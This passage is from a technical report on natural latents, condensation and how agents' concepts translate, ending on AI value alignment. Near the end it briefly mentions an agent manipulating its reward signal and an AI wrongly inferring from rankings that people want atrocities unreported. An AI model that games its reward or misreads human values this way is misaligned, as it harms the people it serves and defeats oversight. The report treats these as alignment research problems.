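If Alice and Bob do this, they end up with the same variable, M (own arithmetic). Each needs to record whether the channel copied and, if it did, what the message was, so M is the message if the output matches the input, and blank otherwise. Given M, input and output are independent except for a negligible remainder. Someone who sees only one view knows the value of M if it isn't blank, so they are uncertain only about whether it is blank. This uncertainty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits for both agents. M is therefore a natural latent for both, with errors about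 20,000 times smaller than those of their original latents. They also agree exactly on what each value of M implies about the views, and disagree only about how often M is blank.

M also meets the post's proposed extra requirement that a natural latent remain natural after an agent updates. Fifty bits of evidence can turn Alice's beliefs into Bob's, and M is natural under both. Some readers questioned whether the definition should require this. One pointed out that a compact experiment can decide between two theories of the brain and change the concepts researchers use, and another expected such abrupt changes at some points. These objections apply to the concepts a researcher favours, but M shows that a suitable latent can stay the same while beliefs about its value change completely.

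Bob may still have no use for M. Dropping it leaves only about a billionth of a bit of dependence unexplained per observation, so he will probably drop it if his capacity is limited. But if his latents explained that dependence too, and so mediated exactly, the translation theorem implies that he would be uncertain about at most 103 bits of the million-bit message in the cases where the channel did copy (own arithmetic). Alice can therefore rely on Bob to have M only if he explains even dependence that he considers almost impossible.

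### Resampled latents

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* was updated in July 2024 with a bound that holds for any two distributions. Each agent builds a latent by resampling, which here means redrawing every view from its distribution given the other views. The bound measures the difference between the two latents as the average KL divergence between their distributions given the views. By the chain rule, the divergence between the agents' predictions of one view given the others is at most the divergence between their predictions of all the views together. Summing over the n views shows that the divergence between the latents is at most n times this total divergence.

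For the channel, the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits, which is also the actual value because Alice and Bob agree about each view on its own (own arithmetic). That is small compared with a million bits. But if the views are a thousand patches of a photograph, agents whose predictions differ by 1 bit could have latents that differ by 1,000 bits. The post calls the bound mediocre for this reason. Showing that the resampled latents have small mediation and redundancy errors takes a separate argument.

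Resampling does not close the information gap either. Bob's resampled latent is nearly always random noise, while Alice's nearly always contains the message. As with M, Alice and Bob agree far more closely on what a given value implies about the views than on how often that value occurs.

### Latents that stay natural in every mixture

M is approximately natural whatever probability an agent gives to copying. Its mediation error stays negligible, and its redundancy errors peak at 1 bit (own arithmetic), when copying and scrambling are equally likely. In that case, X1 has a redundancy error of about half a million bits, and a constant has a mediation error of about the same size.

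*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves a theorem about this kind of stability. Several distributions over the same views are mixed with weights α1, α2 and so on, which add up to 1. The rule for how the latent's value depends on the views stays fixed as the weights change. If the latent is natural to within ε bits at every choice of weights, it is natural to within ε bits for each distribution separately. The proof is to put all the weight on one distribution.

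The theorem came from asking what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. One reader considered a mixture of red cars and red apples. If 99% of the observations are of cars, the latent will mostly describe cars. If it must remain natural when the proportion drops to 1%, it can't contain anything specific to cars, which leaves redness. Another reader, in the discussion under *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, gave the example of a trading firm that averages several models of share prices. Suppose a latent for market conditions can be estimated from either half of the shares, explains the dependence between the halves, and continues to do both however the firm weights its models. Then every model must take market conditions into account. If one model drew prices at random, the latent would stop meeting these conditions as that model's weight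 rose.

The post also includes an attempt to weaken the assumption so that the latent has to be natural at only one set of weights, provided that small changes in the weights have no first-order effect on its errors. The weaker assumption is enough for redundancy, because the redundancy error in the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors in the separate distributions. Distribution j therefore has an error of at most ε/αj.

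For mediation, the weaker version is false (own check). Suppose the two views are single bits that are always equal under one distribution and always opposite under another. In an even mixture they are independent, so a constant mediates with no error, and changing the weights slightly raises the error only in proportion to the square of the change. But under either distribution alone, each bit determines the other, so the constant leaves 1 bit of dependence unexplained. The published proof wrongly treats an average over one distribution's data as an average over another's. A repaired argument bounds the mediation error by ε + log(1/αj), which is exactly 1 bit in this example.

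The version that covers all weights is sound. If Alice knew that Bob's latents mediate at every weight, she could conclude that they mediate under her own predictions too, and the original translation theorem would apply. But she cannot check this condition from her side.

### How close the predictions must be

Alice and Bob disagree almost completely about the channel. She would bet at odds of a quadrillion to one that the output will match, and he would take the other side. Fifty bits seems small only compared with the million bits in the message. The post considers replacing KL divergence with another distance measure, but expresses reluctance because KL divergence fits so well with information theory and thermodynamics. One reader suggested a measure based on interventions, under which two models are close if they lead to similar actions.

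For the purpose of translation, the total variation distance works well. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two agents give to any event, written t here. Suppose Alice's latent has redundancy errors ε1 and ε2 under her own predictions, and Bob's latents mediate exactly under his. Then Bob can guess her latent from his own, and by Alice's reckoning he is wrong with probability at most

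ε1 + ε2/2 + 2t

The argument takes three steps (own arithmetic).

1. By the Hellman–Raviv bound, someone who sees only X1 can guess Alice's latent and be wrong with probability at most ε1/2, and someone who sees only X2 with probability at most ε2/2. The two guesses therefore differ with probability at most (ε1 + ε2)/2 under her predictions, and at most t more under Bob's.
2. In Bob's model the views are independent given his latents, so the guesses are too. Independent guesses cannot match more often than the first guess takes its most likely value. If Bob names that value, he therefore misses the first guess no more often than the two guesses differ.
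3. Going back to Alice's predictions adds at most another t, and going from the first guess to her latent adds at most ε1/2.

Suppose Alice thinks the valley's pond indicates the wrong season one day in a hundred, and Bob thinks it does so two days in a hundred. Then t is 0.01, and Alice's season, read from the leaves, has redundancy errors of 0 and 0.08 bits. The bound on Bob's mistakes is 6%, compared with 4% if their predictions were identical. A small KL divergence is also enough, because it keeps t small. If the divergence is 0.01 bits, t is at most about 0.06. For the channel, t is almost 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

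This bound counts mistakes, so it doesn't depend on how many values the views can take. A bound in bits is much harder to preserve when predictions differ. Suppose Alice gives copying a probability of one in a million and Bob gives it one in a billion. The KL divergence is then below 0.00001 bits in both directions. Bob's constant has a mediation error of 0.001 bits under his predictions, and M's redundancy errors are far smaller under Alice's predictions. If the two agents' predictions were identical, Bob's uncertainty about M would be at most about 0.001 bits. Under Alice's predictions it is 1 bit, because once in a million observations he is missing a million bits (own arithmetic).

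The bound in bits still holds if neither agent ever gives an observation more than K times the probability the other gives it, but it grows by a factor of at most K² (own arithmetic). If the two always agree to within 10%, K² is 1.21, though few real agents would agree that closely about rare events.

### One true distribution

The last proposal in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is to build the theory around a single true distribution and have both agents look for latents that, as far as they can tell, are natural over it. This removes the counterexample. If the channel really copies, Bob's constant latent is a mistake because it leaves a million bits unexplained.

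How long such a mistake lasts depends on how rare the evidence is (own arithmetic). If the channel always behaves in the same way, one observation is enough to tell whether it copies. A mismatch rules out copying, and after a match Bob would give odds of 2^999,950 to 1 in favour of copying. But if the agents disagree about whether a channel copies once in a million uses or once in a billion, they need about a million observations to tell. Two agents who learn from plenty of data about the same world should therefore end up agreeing about what happens often, but may keep disagreeing about what seldom or never appears in the data.

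### Tests on trained networks

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations (the lists of numbers they compute for inputs) converge on a common model of reality, whether the networks learn from images, text or anything else.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision network represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. The score, which is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, was higher for stronger language models.

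The scores were low in absolute terms. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *Back into Plato's Cave* and got 0.135 for the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, where chance would give about 0.01. A score of 0.135 means that, on average, between one and two of the ten neighbours match.

Similarity scores can also be inflated. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity measures rise with network width, and that picking the best-matching pair of layers inflates them further in deep networks. The remedy is to compare each score with scores from data that have no real correspondence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this for 204 pairs of vision and language models by randomly re-pairing the images and captions 500 times and picking the best layers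 again each time. After their own correction, Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that the representations' overall geometry converges, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

That remaining agreement depends on how finely the networks are compared. With only 1,024 images to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbour because the collection has no closer match. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the collection's size alone does not explain the fall. The score for vision and language stayed stable only if the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. In their illustration, the vision network's nearest match for a photograph of a car is another car in the same pose, while the language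 model's is a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

They found the same pattern in ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. On a measure that mostly reflects the few largest directions of variation, agreement between vision and language was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision networks. On a measure that ranks all the distances between images, it was only 51–58%. Longer captions improved agreement up to a length of 100 to 250 words. Language models from different developers ordered items within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the fine detail is not noise.

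The claim that stronger language models agree more with vision networks is in dispute. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend levels off on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision networks less accurately than their average did. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to short, noisy captions. Across 21 language models, they found that general knowledge had a correlation of 0.66 with agreement when the captions were detailed and written by people, and 0.46 when the captions came from Wikipedia. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation to 0.59. Arithmetic ability did not correlate significantly with agreement.

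Even with good captions, the score between vision and language was only just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. It was still higher than the score for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match images with captions. About 100 of the thousands of dimensions in a language model's representation captured most of the agreement. But these tests again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so they show that coarse agreement rises with ability but don't change the finding about fine detail.

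Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data, so they expect the misalignment to persist in larger models. They also find that combined systems fail less often when their vision and language parts are better aligned.

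A vision network takes only images as input and a language model only text, so the pair resembles two players who each see one view rather than two agents who both model all the views. Their similarities are therefore evidence about redundancy. For example, broad categories can be computed from either an image or its caption, but the pose of a car usually can't be computed from the caption. Two vision networks trained on similar photographs are closer to Alice and Bob, and they agree considerably more.

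### Comparisons with people

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues that directly compared people with two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. It used 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects, in which people and the models picked the odd one out. The researchers derived a 66-dimensional space from each group's choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related", and the models' spaces closely matched those of people. However, both models are several generations old, and the task concerns objects that already have everyday names, where agreement should be easiest.

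Other studies use brain scans. If brains and networks approach the same representation, whatever makes networks agree with each other should also make them resemble brains, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues. In line with this, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that the vision models whose responses were closest to human brain activity also agreed most with each other and classified images better. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compares a much larger set, 594 vision models and 36 language models, with brain recordings from people looking at thousands of photographs, and presents the results as evidence of convergence. But it relies on centred kernel alignment, one of the measures whose scores increase with network size, so its scores need the same correction as those between networks.

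### Shared data or a shared world

Networks and people may agree because the world has natural latents that any good predictor would find, or because people made the training data. Critics of the convergence hypotheses point out that photographs, captions and code all record the world at a human scale, through instruments people designed and with subjects people chose. Adding satellite images and medical scans broadens the data but doesn't change this. Koepke and colleagues likewise say that we should expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement about broad categories.

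The training method is another possible cause. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang prove that two simplified networks with only linear layers end up with the same representation up to a rotation, even when they have different widths and depths and are trained on different data. Most solutions that fit the data equally well do not match in this way, but the random steps in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, lead the networks to ones that do. The proof also suggests at least six ways to break the result. If something similar happens in real networks, part of their agreement comes from a training procedure that people's brains may not share.

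Neither explanation rules out translation between people and a machine trained on human data, because the theorem requires the agents to agree about certain views, whatever the reason. But both explanations make it harder to generalize from today's networks to systems that learn in other ways or from other sources. An AI that learned chemistry mainly from its own instruments could predict everything people predict about a reaction and much that they don't. Alice's guarantee would then cover only latents over the views on which the two agents agree. To test which explanation is right, researchers would need networks that share little human-made data and, ideally, were trained by different methods.

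### What similarity scores leave out

Similar representations do not by themselves establish mediation or redundancy. Two networks that each store an exact copy of X1 would get a perfect similarity score, but a copy of X1 generally fails the redundancy condition. The score also does not measure whether the views are still dependent once the representation is known.

A low score does not rule out a shared natural latent either. Suppose Alice and Bob share the season exactly, and we score them on their records of n days in the valley. Each agent's nearest neighbours for a day are k other days with the same record, picked at random when there are more than k. Half of Alice's neighbours also have the right pressure band for Bob, but he picks only k of the many days that qualify. On average they have a fraction 2k/n of their neighbours in common, twice the chance level. For ten neighbours that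 is 2% with 1,024 days, and about one in a million with 15 million days (own arithmetic). The score falls towards zero as n grows with k fixed, but is stable if k grows in proportion to n. Scores for vision and language models behave the same way.

To test the theory's conditions, an experimenter would have to fix a division into views and measure the redundancy and mediation errors directly. The premise about predictions needs a separate test, because these experiments compare representations or similarity judgments, not the probabilities that people and models assign to the same observations. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests looking in trained networks for the pattern in the weather-station example, where weakly shared features should drop out of the best latent one at a time as the connection between two views weakens with distance.

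### Extracting shared variables from paired data

Several machine-learning methods look for shared variables directly. One adapts the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few latent variables and then reconstructs the input from them. The adapted version takes pairs of views and learns one set of latents that both views share and another set for what is unique to each. It thus approximates the Gács–Körner common part when the graph is too large to draw. It has been tested on pairs of synthetic images whose shared factors are known, so the learned latents can be compared with the correct ones. The method is designed to find redundant latents, so mediation has to be checked separately.

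*Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) starts from a classical communication scheme in which one sender transmits a common message to two receivers and a private message to each. Wyner's common information is the length of the shortest possible common message when all the messages together may use no more bits than a single joint description of the data. The Gács–Körner common information is the length of the longest possible common message when neither receiver may get more bits than its own data require. The paper's network learns one common and two private channels for pairs of computer-vision tasks, separating the information both tasks need from the information only one needs. Both tasks are performed on the same image rather than on two views of the world, so the common channel would have to be retrained on such views before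 it could be compared with a natural latent.

Correlation Explanation, a method by Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan, aims at mediation instead. It searches for latents that leave as little dependence as possible between the observed variables, as a reader of *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out. With this method, the errors to check are the redundancy errors.

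## Information that only some views share

Strong redundancy requires any single view to nearly determine the latent. With three or more views, this discards whatever only some of them share.

Suppose the valley gains a third log, in the east. Like the north and south logs, it determines the season, because it records whether swallows are present, and they are present exactly in summer. The north and east logs also record whether the river that passes both is high, which it is on half the days in each season. The north log still records rain and the south log wind. Because the south log does not record the river level, a strongly redundant latent over all three logs can contain only the season.

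The season doesn't explain everything the logs share. For n views, the mediation error is the dependence that remains among all of them given the latent:

H(X1|Λ) + … + H(Xn|Λ) − H(X1,…,Xn|Λ)

Conditioning on a constant leaves 3 bits of dependence among the three logs, and conditioning on the season leaves 1 bit, which comes from the river (own arithmetic). The logs therefore have no exact natural latent under strong redundancy, and using the season as the latent provides no guarantee for someone who cares about floods.

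### Three bits and weak redundancy

Views can also depend on each other when no two of them share any information. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the bits are independent, but together they determine the third. The three bits have 2 bits of entropy in total instead of 3, so there is 1 bit of dependence to explain.

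Only a constant is strongly redundant here, because X1 and X2 are independent, and a variable that each determined on its own would be independent of itself. Allowing small errors changes little. Since a constant mediates exactly between X1 and X2, the translation theorem implies that a latent with redundancy errors ε1 and ε2 has at most ε1 + ε2 bits of entropy (own calculation). The three bits obey a deterministic constraint, but for an exact natural latent Wentworth and Lorell require a constraint in which each view separately determines the same value.

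Weak redundancy requires only that the remaining views approximately determine the latent when any one view is left out, meaning that H(Λ | all views except Xi) ≤ ε for every i. The full record of the three bits meets this condition with no error. It also mediates with no error, because knowing it leaves no uncertainty about the views. The river is weakly redundant too, because if either the north or the east log is missing, the other still records it.

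Weak redundancy also carries a guarantee. If Bob's latents explain all the dependence among the three bits, then X3 is independent of the other two bits given those latents. But X3 is also a function of those two bits, so it cannot vary once the latents are known. The same holds for X1 and X2, so Bob's latents must determine all three bits (own arithmetic). This guarantee requires Bob's latents to mediate among all the views at once, whereas strong redundancy requires them to mediate only between some pair. The error bound also adds one term per view, which made it useless for the thousand die rolls.

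Another drawback is that a weak natural latent combines everything into one variable. In the valley example, it merges the season and the river into a single 2-bit variable, which doesn't show that the river is unrelated to the south log. In the three-bit example, it is a copy of the data.

### One latent for each set of views

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation sorts information by which views share it. Each agent has one latent for every non-empty set of views, and that set is the latent's scope. Many of these latents may be constants. The agent must be able to rebuild each view exactly from the latents whose scope includes it.

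The valley's three logs have seven possible scopes. The season's scope is all three logs, the river's is the north and east logs, the rain's is the north log alone, and the wind's is the south log alone. The other three scopes are empty. Natural latents leave out details found in only one log, such as the rain, while condensation gives them their own latents.

*Condensation*, a review of the theory, compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched small. A notebook on differential equations should have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because otherwise the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

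The questions correspond to views. To describe a set B of views, the agent reads every latent Y_A whose scope A overlaps B. The score is

S(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents above Y_A)

where the sum runs over those scopes. One latent is above another if its scope contains the whole of the other's scope and at least one more view. The score uses conditional entropies because anyone who reads a latent also reads those above it and can use them to shorten its description. S(B) can never be less than H(X_B), the entropy of the views in B, because the latents read are enough to rebuild those views.

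The table shows the scores for three ways of storing the river (own arithmetic).

| | South log | North and east logs | All three logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the logs | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| River in one latent for north and east | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| Separate copies for north and for east | 2 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| River in the latent for all three logs | 3 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |

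### Conditions for a perfect score

A condensation is perfect if S(B) = H(X_B) for every set B. Any excess has two parts, neither of which can be negative. One is the uncertainty about the latents read that remains given the views in B. The other is the dependence among those latents that the latents above them don't explain. A condensation is therefore perfect exactly when it meets two conditions:

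- Any one view in a latent's scope determines the latent.
- Latents depend on each other only through the latents above them.

The first condition is strong redundancy applied only to the views that a latent concerns. The river satisfies this condition because the south log no longer has to determine the river.

The three XOR bits have no perfect or nearly perfect condensation. If we add the scores of the three single bits, subtract the scores of the three pairs, and add the score of all three bits together, every latent cancels out except the one whose scope is all three, so the result cannot be negative. The same sum for the entropies is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1. The four added scores must therefore exceed their entropies by at least 1 bit in total, so at least one is too high by at least a quarter of a bit (own arithmetic). This sum of entropies is called the interaction information, and *Condensation*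 gives the fact that it can be negative as the reason good condensations don't always exist.

### Thirty-six points in paired clusters

A larger example has 36 points in a plane, which belong to four clusters. The clusters form two pairs, and the clusters in each pair are fairly close together. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

One model generates the points in sequence, each depending on all the earlier ones. It scores perfectly for the first point and for all 36 together. But the last point depends on the randomness behind every earlier point, so describing it alone takes as much information as describing the whole set. A neural network that generates all the points from a single random vector does worse, scoring well only for the full set, because even the first point requires the whole vector.

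The better model has a latent for the shape, one for the centre of each pair, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for the random offset of each point. That makes 43 latents, of which only four are needed to describe any one point (own arithmetic). The scores are much closer to the entropies for most sets of points, but they aren't perfect. A single point gives a fairly good estimate of its cluster's centre, but not an exact one, and it reveals little about the shape. (The centres would also need rounding, as the coin's bias did, to keep their entropy finite.)

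Strong redundancy over all 36 points would discard every centre. A weak natural latent would combine the shape and all six centres into a single variable. Condensation keeps them as separate variables and specifies which points each one concerns.

### The agreement theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same views. For any set A of views, collect all of Alice's latents whose scope includes all of A, and do the same for Bob. By the theorem, each collection is a function of the other. So a latent, together with all the latents whose scope contains its own, has a match in the other agent's model.

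A single latent in one agent's model need not have a counterpart in the other's. Suppose Alice's latent for the north and east logs is whether the river is high, and Bob's is whether its level is unusual for the season, that is, high in summer or low in winter. Both condensations are perfect. Someone who knows only that the river is high still has a full bit of uncertainty about whether its level is unusual. An agent who also knows the season can work out the other's latent (own arithmetic).

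The proof applies the mediator-determines-redund theorem once for each view after the first. Let W be the collection of Alice's latents whose scope includes all of A.

1. Each view in A determines W, and Bob can rebuild each view from his latents that concern it. So W is a function of his latents for the first view, and also of his latents for the second.
2. These two groups of Bob's latents are independent given the latents that belong to both. The latents in both groups therefore mediate between the groups, and W is redundant across them. So W is a function of the latents in both groups.
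3. Repeating this for each further view in A leaves only the latents whose scope includes the whole of A.

The proof for translating from Alice to Bob uses only the redundancy of Alice's latents and the way Bob's latents depend on each other. The proof for the other direction swaps Alice and Bob.

### When the scores are only nearly perfect

If every score is within ε bits of the entropy, each view in A adds at most ε bits of error, and so does each repetition of the argument. For a set of m views, knowing Bob's collection then leaves at most (2m − 1)ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's, by this report's own arithmetic. This bound is 3ε for two views, as in the translation theorem, but 71ε for a latent that concerns all 36 points.

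Eisenstat's general theorem uses groups of views instead of single ones, so a few steps may be enough. It also lets Alice include some of Bob's neighbouring latents, in case information she keeps in one latent is spread across several of his. The bound adds up how poorly the chosen groups of views reveal her latents and how far his latents break the required pattern of dependence.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes a condition called almost perfect condensation, which makes the theorem easier to interpret. The number of latents must be limited, they must nearly have the required pattern of dependence, and any set of more than k views in a latent's scope must nearly determine that latent. For example, it takes several points to infer the shape of a cluster. He also calls latents well separated if, for any two of them, the scope of at least one includes enough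 views that are outside the other's scope, with an exception for latents that concern a single view.

How closely two almost perfect condensations match depends on this separation. If both are well separated, their latents pair off one to one. If only one is well separated, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent is nearly determined by a few of the other agent's latents. Eisenstat discusses these results informally, without proofs. Even the one-to-one pairing must involve the latents above, because the example of the unusual river works with any number of logs (own arithmetic).

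A random walk, which moves up or down by one at each step, illustrates the weakest case. One agent divides the walk into smaller and smaller intervals and keeps the position at each dividing point. Another does the same with different dividing points. The two agents' latents don't correspond one to one, but a few of one agent's positions give a good estimate of any position the other keeps.

Ordinary scenes may fall into this case too. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the rough shape of the whole tree and others the shapes of its branches. If a branch is almost as large as the tree, the views needed to learn the tree's shape may include most of those that show the branch, and the two latents aren't well separated. Eisenstat's worked example of an almost perfect condensation uses biased dice, each rolled for many of the observations. He would like less artificial examples.

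### Converting between the two theories

Three results from March 2026 connect condensation to natural latents. Let ε now be the largest amount by which any score exceeds its entropy.

The first result gives a weak natural latent for any set B of views. Alice bundles all her latents that concern at least two of the views in B. If one view is missing, every latent in the bundle still concerns at least one of the others, so the remaining views nearly determine the bundle. The latents outside the bundle concern at most one view in B, so they add almost no dependence between the views. Both approximations have error at most ε.

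The second result gives a strong natural latent when B has no finer shared structure, meaning that the latents concerning all of B nearly determine the bundle. Those latents are then strongly redundant and nearly mediate. The north and east logs meet this condition, and their natural latent is the season and the river. The set of all three logs fails the condition because only two of them share the river. If the latents concerning all of B leave δ bits of uncertainty about the bundle, the mediation error can rise by δ for each view (own arithmetic).

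The third result turns a natural latent with strong redundancy into a condensation. The natural latent Λ has all the views as its scope, and each view Xi also gets its own latent, which contains a full copy of Xi. The score for a set B is then H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xi|Λ) over the views in B. If the natural latent's errors are at most ε, imperfect mediation and imperfect redundancy each raise the score by at most ε, so the condensation's error is at most 2ε. The uniqueness of a single natural latent then follows as a special case of the agreement theorem.

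A weak natural latent can't always be converted in this way. For the three XOR bits, the full record is an exact weak natural latent, but every condensation scores at least a quarter of a bit too high.

### What Alice gains and what it costs

Condensation recovers the river, but not what the XOR bits share. Alice doesn't always need condensation, though. The season and the river are strongly redundant over the north and east logs alone, so the original theorem applies to that pair, and any agent whose latents mediate between those two logs must encode the river in them. Alice can also recover the dependence among the XOR bits by treating X1 and X2 as one view and X3 as the other. X3 is then an exact natural latent (own calculation).

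Condensation also shows where the river is in Bob's model. Alice can compute the river using only those of his latents that concern both the north and east logs. But Bob must have sorted his latents so that they depend on each other only through those above them, which the original theorem does not require. If he hasn't, she can treat all his latents as a single latent that concerns every view. The agreement theorem then guarantees only that the river is somewhere in his model, as the original theorem does (own arithmetic).

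The guarantee about an individual concept is also weaker. A natural latent has its own counterpart, whereas Alice's river variable may match Bob's only when both are combined with the season. If she asks Bob to keep his river variable at a certain value, he may keep the river unusual for the season, with high water in summer and low water in winter.

*Condensation and relevance* points out that both theories start from variables the agents already share, so condensation doesn't help if Alice and Bob divide the world differently. *Condensation* also objects that the score doesn't include the amount of computation required, and that the rule requiring the clerk to fetch every notebook with a matching tag is hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible.

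Early experiments have tested the score but not the agreement theorem. *Elementary condensation* (2026) applies the score to features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On synthetic data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best score, well ahead of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. The autoencoder also did best when the small language model GPT-2 processed the openings of children's stories. But when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, principal component analysis did better, because the autoencoder used up its yes-or-no features on individual words. The post suggests testing the theorem by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find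 the same concepts with the same scopes.

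## What a small translation error does to values

The cost to Alice of a translation error depends on what she values, as well as on the number of bits.

### Goals that refer to an old model

An agent can face a translation problem even when it works alone. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an ontological crisis as a case where an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. The paper's example is an agent that uses classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers wrote the goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all.

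Programmers could avoid the problem by writing the goal in terms of sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way and maximizes the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

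He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let U be a utility function, which assigns each state of the old model a number for how desirable it is. The agent looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The desirability of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution, written U∘φ. To choose φ, the agent also looks for a map in the opposite direction and adjusts both maps until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible, measuring the remaining mismatch with KL divergences.

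De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the agent still aims for the right-hand end. The new middle square corresponded about equally to the two inner squares of the old corridor. If the goal had been the third of the original four squares, the translated goal would have given full value to the fourth of the five squares and about half value to the middle one (own arithmetic).

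De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth poses the question for a person and an AI that tries to help them. Suppose the AI shows the person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a mass killing is happening in a country that gets little news coverage, and the pictures don't show it. The person ranks that world as high as one without the killing, and ranks worlds low only when mass graves appear in the news. The AI may conclude from these rankings that people want mass killings to go unreported.

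To correct this, the AI could aim for what the person values instead of their estimate of it, but the person's values take as inputs latents that belong to the person's model. The AI may predict poorly if it uses that model, and the things the person values may not be defined in a better one. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latents in the person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. He expects some latents, such as the happiness of ghosts, to have no counterpart. Others, such as trees, should have one, since an alien could also notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one gives information about the rest.

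### Natural latents as translatable targets

Wentworth's remark about trees is close to the redundancy condition, and natural latents give "correspond" the exact meaning that one agent's latents determine the other's. To supply targets for an AI, the argument adds to the translation theorem the premise that Alice's utility is a function of some latent Λ in her model. For the theorem to apply to Λ with the AI as Bob, two views must each nearly determine Λ, and Bob must predict those views as Alice does and have latents that explain the dependence between them. Wentworth and Lorell warn that a given set of views may have no natural latent, so Alice has to check for one for each thing she values.

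So Bob's latents nearly determine Λ, and therefore how well things are going by Alice's standards. In de Blanc's terms, a good φ exists, but it still has to be found.

De Blanc's temperature example fits these premises fairly well. The classical model correctly predicts what thermometers in two parts of the region will show. If the quantum model makes the same predictions and explains why the readings agree, its variables, whether or not they include atoms, determine the temperature about as precisely as each thermometer does. The corridor example does not fit, because the walk from one end to the other takes three steps in the old model and four in the new one. The two models therefore predict different observations, and the theorem does not apply. Natural latents thus help more with a crisis in which the new model explains the same facts differently than with one in which the old model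 got the facts wrong.

### The expected loss

Suppose that Alice's utilities for the best and worst values of Λ differ by R, and that Bob has ε bits of uncertainty about Λ given his own latents. By the Hellman–Raviv bound, his best guess is wrong with probability at most ε/2. A correct guess gives him the correct utility, and a wrong guess gives him one that is off by at most R. His expected error is therefore at most

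Rε/2

(own arithmetic). This holds as long as the joint distribution of the two agents' latents stays the same, which Bob's own actions could change.

The formula also bounds Alice's loss when Bob makes a choice for her that has no effect on Λ. For example, he might decide whether to heat her house today based on his guess of the season. If he guesses correctly, he chooses as she would have. Otherwise, she loses at most R, which is now the most she can lose from one bad choice.

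De Blanc's agent averages U over the old states that φ allows, rather than guessing. If Bob does the same with Alice's utilities, the average size of his error is still at most Rε/2 (own arithmetic). Let a be the probability, given what Bob knows, that the true utility is above his average. The expected size of his error is then at most 2a(1−a)R. The question of whether the true utility is above his average has an entropy of at least 4a(1−a) bits, and this entropy cannot exceed his uncertainty about Λ.

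In the four-by-four table with 1% noise, let Alice's latent be the block label read from X1 and Bob's the label read from X2. Suppose Alice values one block at 100 points and the other at 0. The earlier limit of 2.3% wrong guesses then limits Bob's expected error to 2.3 points, and the actual rate of 0.5% gives an average error of 0.5 points (own arithmetic). If nothing Alice cares about is worth much more than 100 points, she can reasonably delegate the decision to Bob.

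### Rare distinctions

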